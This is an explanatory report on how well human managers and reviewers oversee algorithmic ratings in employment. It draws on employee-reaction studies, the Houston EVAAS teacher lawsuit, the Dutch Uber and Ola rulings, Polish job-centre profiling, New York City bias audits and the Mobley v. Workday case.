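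Human Resources Online's *Employees more likely to quit when AI makes promotion and pay decisions* reported in June 2026 on a study from Hong Kong and Macau. Shin, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Resource Management (HRM)*, ran three online experiments. CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* says nearly 700 people took part, recruited through the platform Prolific. They imagined either an AI system or a human manager deciding on their promotion or reviewing their performance.

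The first experiment, on promotion, measured how much people wanted to leave. The second, on performance evaluation, also measured their emotional commitment to the employer. The third added workplace climate and the wish to punish the company, for example by warning others not to work there. Participants felt more like a part in a machine when AI was used, and this feeling was associated with less commitment and a stronger wish to leave. The effect was larger in workplaces with a collaborative climate, where a decision by software may seem to break a promise. The study's abstract does not mention pay decisions, despite the headlines.

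The experiments compared an AI system with a human manager. Neither the abstract nor the university's account describes a group whose manager decided with AI advice. Choi predicts that the harm "should be substantially mitigated" if AI only assists. This matters in practice because in 71% of the uses in the Singapore survey, AI either recommends options or makes a decision that a person must approve. A useful follow-up would compare both arrangements with a manager alone and with AI alone.

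Participants also only imagined the decision, so wanting to leave the job had no consequences for them. Emily Zitek of Cornell University and her colleagues observed some actual behaviour. Digital Journal's *Workplace coercion* describes their four experiments with nearly 1,200 people. In two of them, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them and gave them the same message to try harder. Those who believed that AI was monitoring them produced fewer ideas. In one of these two experiments, more than 30% criticised the AI monitoring, compared with about 7% for human monitoring.

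In the fourth experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre where people or AI analysed their calls. When the analysis was used to give them feedback for their development, AI monitoring no longer made them want to quit more than human monitoring did. Johnson & Johnson's promise to keep inferred skills out of performance reviews may have helped for the same reason. Zitek thinks people object to being evaluated straight from the data, with no chance to put it in context. If she is right, Ruth might benefit more from being invited to add the missing refits than from having a manager sign off on her rating.

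People subject to such systems also report problems. *Computer in command* (2024), by the European progressive foundation FEPS and Nordic think tanks, surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76% experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. Those who did reported less autonomy, heavier workloads, more stress and more worry about their jobs. Employers may introduce this software mostly in jobs that were already stressful, so it may not have caused all these differences.

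Workers can think AI would be fairer and still not want an AI boss. In a survey for Resume Now's *AI Trends Heading Into 2026* (2025), 55% of workers believed AI could make better promotion decisions than people, yet 62% preferred a human manager. Resume Now sells an AI résumé builder.

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology suggest that people are sometimes more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if AI made it, and that they may notice AI bias less than human bias. HKUST (2026) therefore recommends clear explanations, formal appeals and human review. An employee who assumes that the software is neutral has little reason to appeal against a wrong rating, so an employer can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its ratings are right.

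## Court rulings, audits and records of systems in use

An employer that says in a survey that a person confirms every AI rating doesn't have to prove the claim, but in court it may have to. Documents from a case can show what the reviewer could see, what she was allowed to change and how often she changed anything. The cases below concern teachers, drivers, unemployed people and job applicants. The teachers' case is closest to an ordinary appraisal because a formula rated the performance of people already in the job.

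### Houston's teachers and a score nobody could check

From 2011, the Houston school district appraised its teachers on classroom practice, professional expectations and their students' performance. For student performance it used EVAAS, a statistical model that it licensed from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), explains how the model worked. It compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was, and sorted teachers into five bands:

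| Score divided by standard error | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to less than 2 | Above |
| −1 to less than 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to less than −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

Suppose a teacher's score is 3 points above average. If the standard error is 2, her index is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, and she is rated "above". If the standard error is 4, her index is 0.75 and she is rated as not detectably different from average. A tiny change in the index can also change a teacher's rating. The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, although the first is rated "well below" and the second "below".

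Formally, people had a lot of power over the outcome. The district said the score was just one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence and address the school board before it decided. Few companies offer similar protections to an employee who is denied a promotion.

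But nobody at the hearing, including the hearing officer, could check whether the score was right. SAS treated its formula and software as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not verify or audit the scores. Teachers could not recalculate their own scores, and their expert failed to do so despite having far more access than a teacher would. If someone did find a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. Ruth's manager, by contrast, can check her level of 2 against the completion dates of her refits.

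The district also pressured the people who were supposed to use their judgement. In 2012 it made low value-added scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it evaluated principals on whether the district met that goal. The court wrote that it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer would or could freely disregard the score.

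The president of the teachers' union identified 12 members who had lost their continuing contracts over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings. The right to appeal offers little protection if employees expect to lose and leave before using it.

By its own figures, the district parted with 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of the teachers it rated ineffective in the three school years from 2011 to 2014, far below its goal of 85%. Principals may have protected teachers they knew to be good, or dismissals may be slow and replacements hard to find. The figures don't show which, but they do show that teachers did not automatically lose their jobs after a low score.

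The teachers also alleged that supervisors had to bring their ratings of classroom practice into line with the EVAAS score, a concern that matters for any system with several criteria. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found enough evidence to leave the question open. In 2014–15, student performance counted for 30% of the appraisal and classroom practice for 50%. If supervisors did adjust their ratings to match, the formula influenced criteria worth 80% of the appraisal, not 30%.

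The court let only one claim go forward: that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because someone had destroyed them. The court rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, since the teachers' own expert had conceded that they correlated with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The case was therefore about whether the district had calculated the scores correctly, not whether they measured good teaching.

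The district had stopped using EVAAS by 2016 and settled in October 2017 without a trial. According to the national teachers' union, the AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the method. The teachers' claim rested on a constitutional limit on public bodies, so an employee of a private retailer, like Ruth, could not bring the same claim.

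### Uber and Ola drivers

Houston had a human check, but the people responsible for it lacked the information they needed to check the ratings, while the courts in the Dutch cases had to decide whether there had been a human check.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam to find out how software had made decisions about them. In the first ruling against Ola, the court found that drivers had been subject to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which entitled them to that article's safeguards, including human intervention (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said that to his knowledge no court had previously made such a finding about workers.

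Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income. It said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and the lower court accepted this. In April 2023, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

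WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before they lost their accounts. A driver may know things that are not in the fraud software's data, such as why he took a detour, and a reviewer who never asks him has roughly the same information the software used. Uber would have had a stronger case if it could have shown what else its reviewers looked at, or how many drivers they had cleared after the software flagged them.

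Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers. An employer's statement that "our staff check every case" can evidently satisfy one judge but not another if there is little evidence to support it. Even an employer that is confident in its managers therefore has reason to keep the kind of override log described earlier.

WageIndicator describes a companion case to the dismissal rulings, in which drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings. The court treated these processes as automated decisions too. A driver's average rating is more like an appraisal score than a fraud alert is, though it comes from customers who shared one journey with the driver rather than from a manager.

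The drivers mainly won access to information. In the deactivation case, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court did not accept trade secrets as grounds for withholding information needed to explain the decisions. The judgment therefore establishes that the human review lacked substance, but not that the fraud accusations were false.

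In October 2023, a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to provide information as required, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). At that daily rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay.

### Poland's job centres, where staff changed 1 profile in 172

Neither case produced a count of how often reviewers disagreed with the software. There is a count from Poland, but it is for a system used on unemployed people rather than employees. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, says job centres used the system from 2014 to 2019 to sort people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Most people in the third profile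 got no support in practice, and nobody could appeal.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the software worked in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. It used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and time out of work, came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview by choosing from fixed lists. The software added up the points and proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change.

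Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had made at least one change, which shows that many knew they could. On average, there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor had profiled that many, the rate would mean about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or nearly three for each one who made any.

A rate this low doesn't prove that counsellors were inattentive, since a perfect reviewer would have changed only 0.5% of profiles if the software had been right 99.5% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how many profiles were wrong, but there is little reason to believe the software was that accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the software failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the developers had misapplied a psychometric model,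 misconceived the main variable, and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

The working conditions also suggest that review was weak. In December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. One understaffed office handled 60 to 70 people a day. Staff could accept the proposed profile with no extra effort, but to change it they had to write a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all changes.

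The training materials described overrides narrowly, as a way for counsellors to change a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match his answers. This treats the unemployed person as the likely source of error and does little to help counsellors notice when the formula is wrong.

Counsellors still had a great deal of influence before the score appeared. One question asked what made it hard for the person to find work and offered 22 answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that the person was placed in the third profile regardless of the automatic score. Counsellors also had to decide whether "I'd commute three hours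 if the pay were good" counted as a yes.

The choices about answers would not appear as overrides. The unemployed person couldn't correct them, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer list.

Managers have similar influence over AI ratings. Ruth's manager could upload four refit reports before the software next updates her skills, or neglect to, and either choice might change her level more than an override would. The log would show no disagreement between him and the software. An employer that wants to know how much its managers affect ratings therefore needs to record changes to the evidence as well as to the score.

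*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later study of the same system, identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as the factors that shape such oversight. Earlier research had concentrated on the reviewer's cognitive limitations. If this broader explanation is right, a course on automation bias would have done little for a counsellor who had five minutes per interview and a warning on the screen.

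The Polish override rate is not a good estimate of the rate for appraisals. A counsellor typically met a stranger for a few minutes, while a manager has known an employee for months or years and has far fewer cases. But some HR software, like the Polish system, asks for a reason only when the user changes something, and that part of the Polish experience should apply to appraisals too.

### Missing audits in New York City

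New York City's Local Law 144 should also create a public record, because employers that use a covered tool must publish a summary of the tool's annual bias audit. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the law allows civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day and that the State Comptroller audited its enforcement in December 2025. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost an employer up to $547,500.

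The number of published audits is a poor measure of compliance because an outsider can't tell why an employer's website has no audit on it. If someone checks the websites of 400 employers and finds audit summaries on 20, some of the other 380 may not use a scoring tool. Others may use one but say that it only advises their managers and counts for less than the managers' own opinion, which would exempt it from the law. The rest should have published an audit and didn't.

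To tell employers that have no covered tool from those that have broken the law, the city would have to find out how each one actually uses the score. An employer may also sincerely believe its tool is advisory and be wrong, like the Houston district when it called its score "one factor". Employees can't easily help, because those who receive no notice don't know which kind of employer they have.

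A published audit would reveal little about human supervision because it covers only the tool's results. An employer could publish a clean audit every year even if its managers approved every list without opening any files.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important pending US case is about whether a software vendor can be liable for its ratings if its customers make the final decisions. Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and been rejected every time. He and other applicants claim the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether it does.

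One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Recruiters see the label and decide how to use it. Workday told The Spokesman-Review that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*).

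That argument has not ended the case. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to pursue their age claim together. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend anyone, apparently because its software can't reject an applicant without some involvement from the employer. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin replied that the claim was about software taking part in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection. How much weight each employer gave the labels also didn't matter at this stage. The shared question was whether the software put older applicants at a disadvantage.

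The standard at this stage was low. The applicants needed substantial allegations, not proof, and the main effect of the order was to let other people know that they could join. More than 15,000 have done so. Several further steps followed in 2026:

| Month | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | The judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data as privileged |
| June | She kept the claims under California law in the case |
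| July | She refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring this type of age claim |
| September | The applicants asked to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability |
| November | Workday opposed the class and asked her to break up the group with age claims |

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* lists the rulings, and Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reports the September request. A hearing on both November filings is due on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

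The applicants' evidence about human review is indirect. Many received rejections very soon after applying, often at night or at weekends, and they argue that no person could have considered each application. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, describes this argument. The timing is suggestive, but a recruiter might reject people during the day and leave the system to send the emails overnight. A record of when the recruiter opened each application, and for how long, would be much better evidence.

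According to Duane Morris, they also state in their motion that rejection rates for Black applicants differed from the expected rate by more than 18 standard deviations. Chance is an implausible explanation for that difference, but the figure doesn't measure the size of the gap, because in a very large sample even a small gap is many standard deviations wide. With 100,000 applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 90% and 92.3% are about 18 standard deviations apart. The worse-off group's success rate is then 77% of the other group's, which would fail the four-fifths screen. With a million applicants in each group, rejection rates of 90% and 90.75% are also about 18 standard deviations apart, but the ratio of success rates is about 93%, which would pass.

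Workday replies that the applicants haven't shown that its software scored most of them. More than 11,500 organisations use its products, and each decides whether to switch on the disputed features. Workday says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. It adds that the applicants' expert lacked the data to analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities.

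This is a fair criticism of using a rejection as evidence that software was involved, since most applications fail with or without it. But it doesn't show that the features make no difference. Testing that would require comparing how often similar applicants of different ages got through at employers with and without the features.

Workday says that recruiters make the decisions, but a recruiter could defend a decision by saying that she relied on Workday's label. Some lawmakers have tried to rule out the recruiter's defence. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

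The case has some relevance to promotion, mainly through its reasoning. The judge was concerned about software that helps decide who gets a "foot in the door" for an interview, and a promotion shortlist has the same function. If a label can disadvantage applicants even though recruiters make the final choice, a skill level can do the same to employees when a panel decides on promotions.

The facts apply less well to promotions, because a promotion panel can learn more about its candidates than a recruiter can. Statistical evidence would also be far weaker. If 20 older and 20 younger employees wanted a promotion and two older and six younger ones were shortlisted, the older group's success rate would be only a third of the younger group's, but a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance almost one time in four. Employees would usually need results from many rounds,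 or internal documents like those in Houston.

### Which cases become public

Lawsuits make human review of AI ratings look less reliable than it is, because people rarely sue over a rating that someone corrected in time. Suppose 900 of 1,000 employers review AI ratings carefully and 100 barely look at them. If 1% of the careful employers and 30% of the careless ones end up in court, there will be nine cases against the first group and 30 against the second. The careless employers would then account for about three quarters of the cases, although they make up only a tenth of all employers.

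On the other hand, many failures stay hidden, which makes them seem rarer than they are. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* reports that there have been few lawsuits over such tools, and that experts think this may be because many applicants don't know employers use them. Employees like Ruth may not know either.

People who do sue may never find out what the software did. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent rulings in hiring cases which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI. Similarly, no court decided whether Houston's supervisors had altered their ratings to match the formula, because the judge held that the teachers' claim about this would fail even if the supervisors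 had done so.

Evidence of successful review is even harder to find. The Polish figures show how many profiles counsellors changed, but not how many of the changes were right. If Ruth's manager corrects her level before the promotion round, the only record may be a line in an HR log. Her employer has little reason to publish that line, and privacy is a good reason not to. It could instead publish totals, such as how many ratings managers changed and how many of those changes an independent assessor agreed with. Poland's override rate is available because a ministry ran the system and reported on it, but a private company can generally withhold its own.
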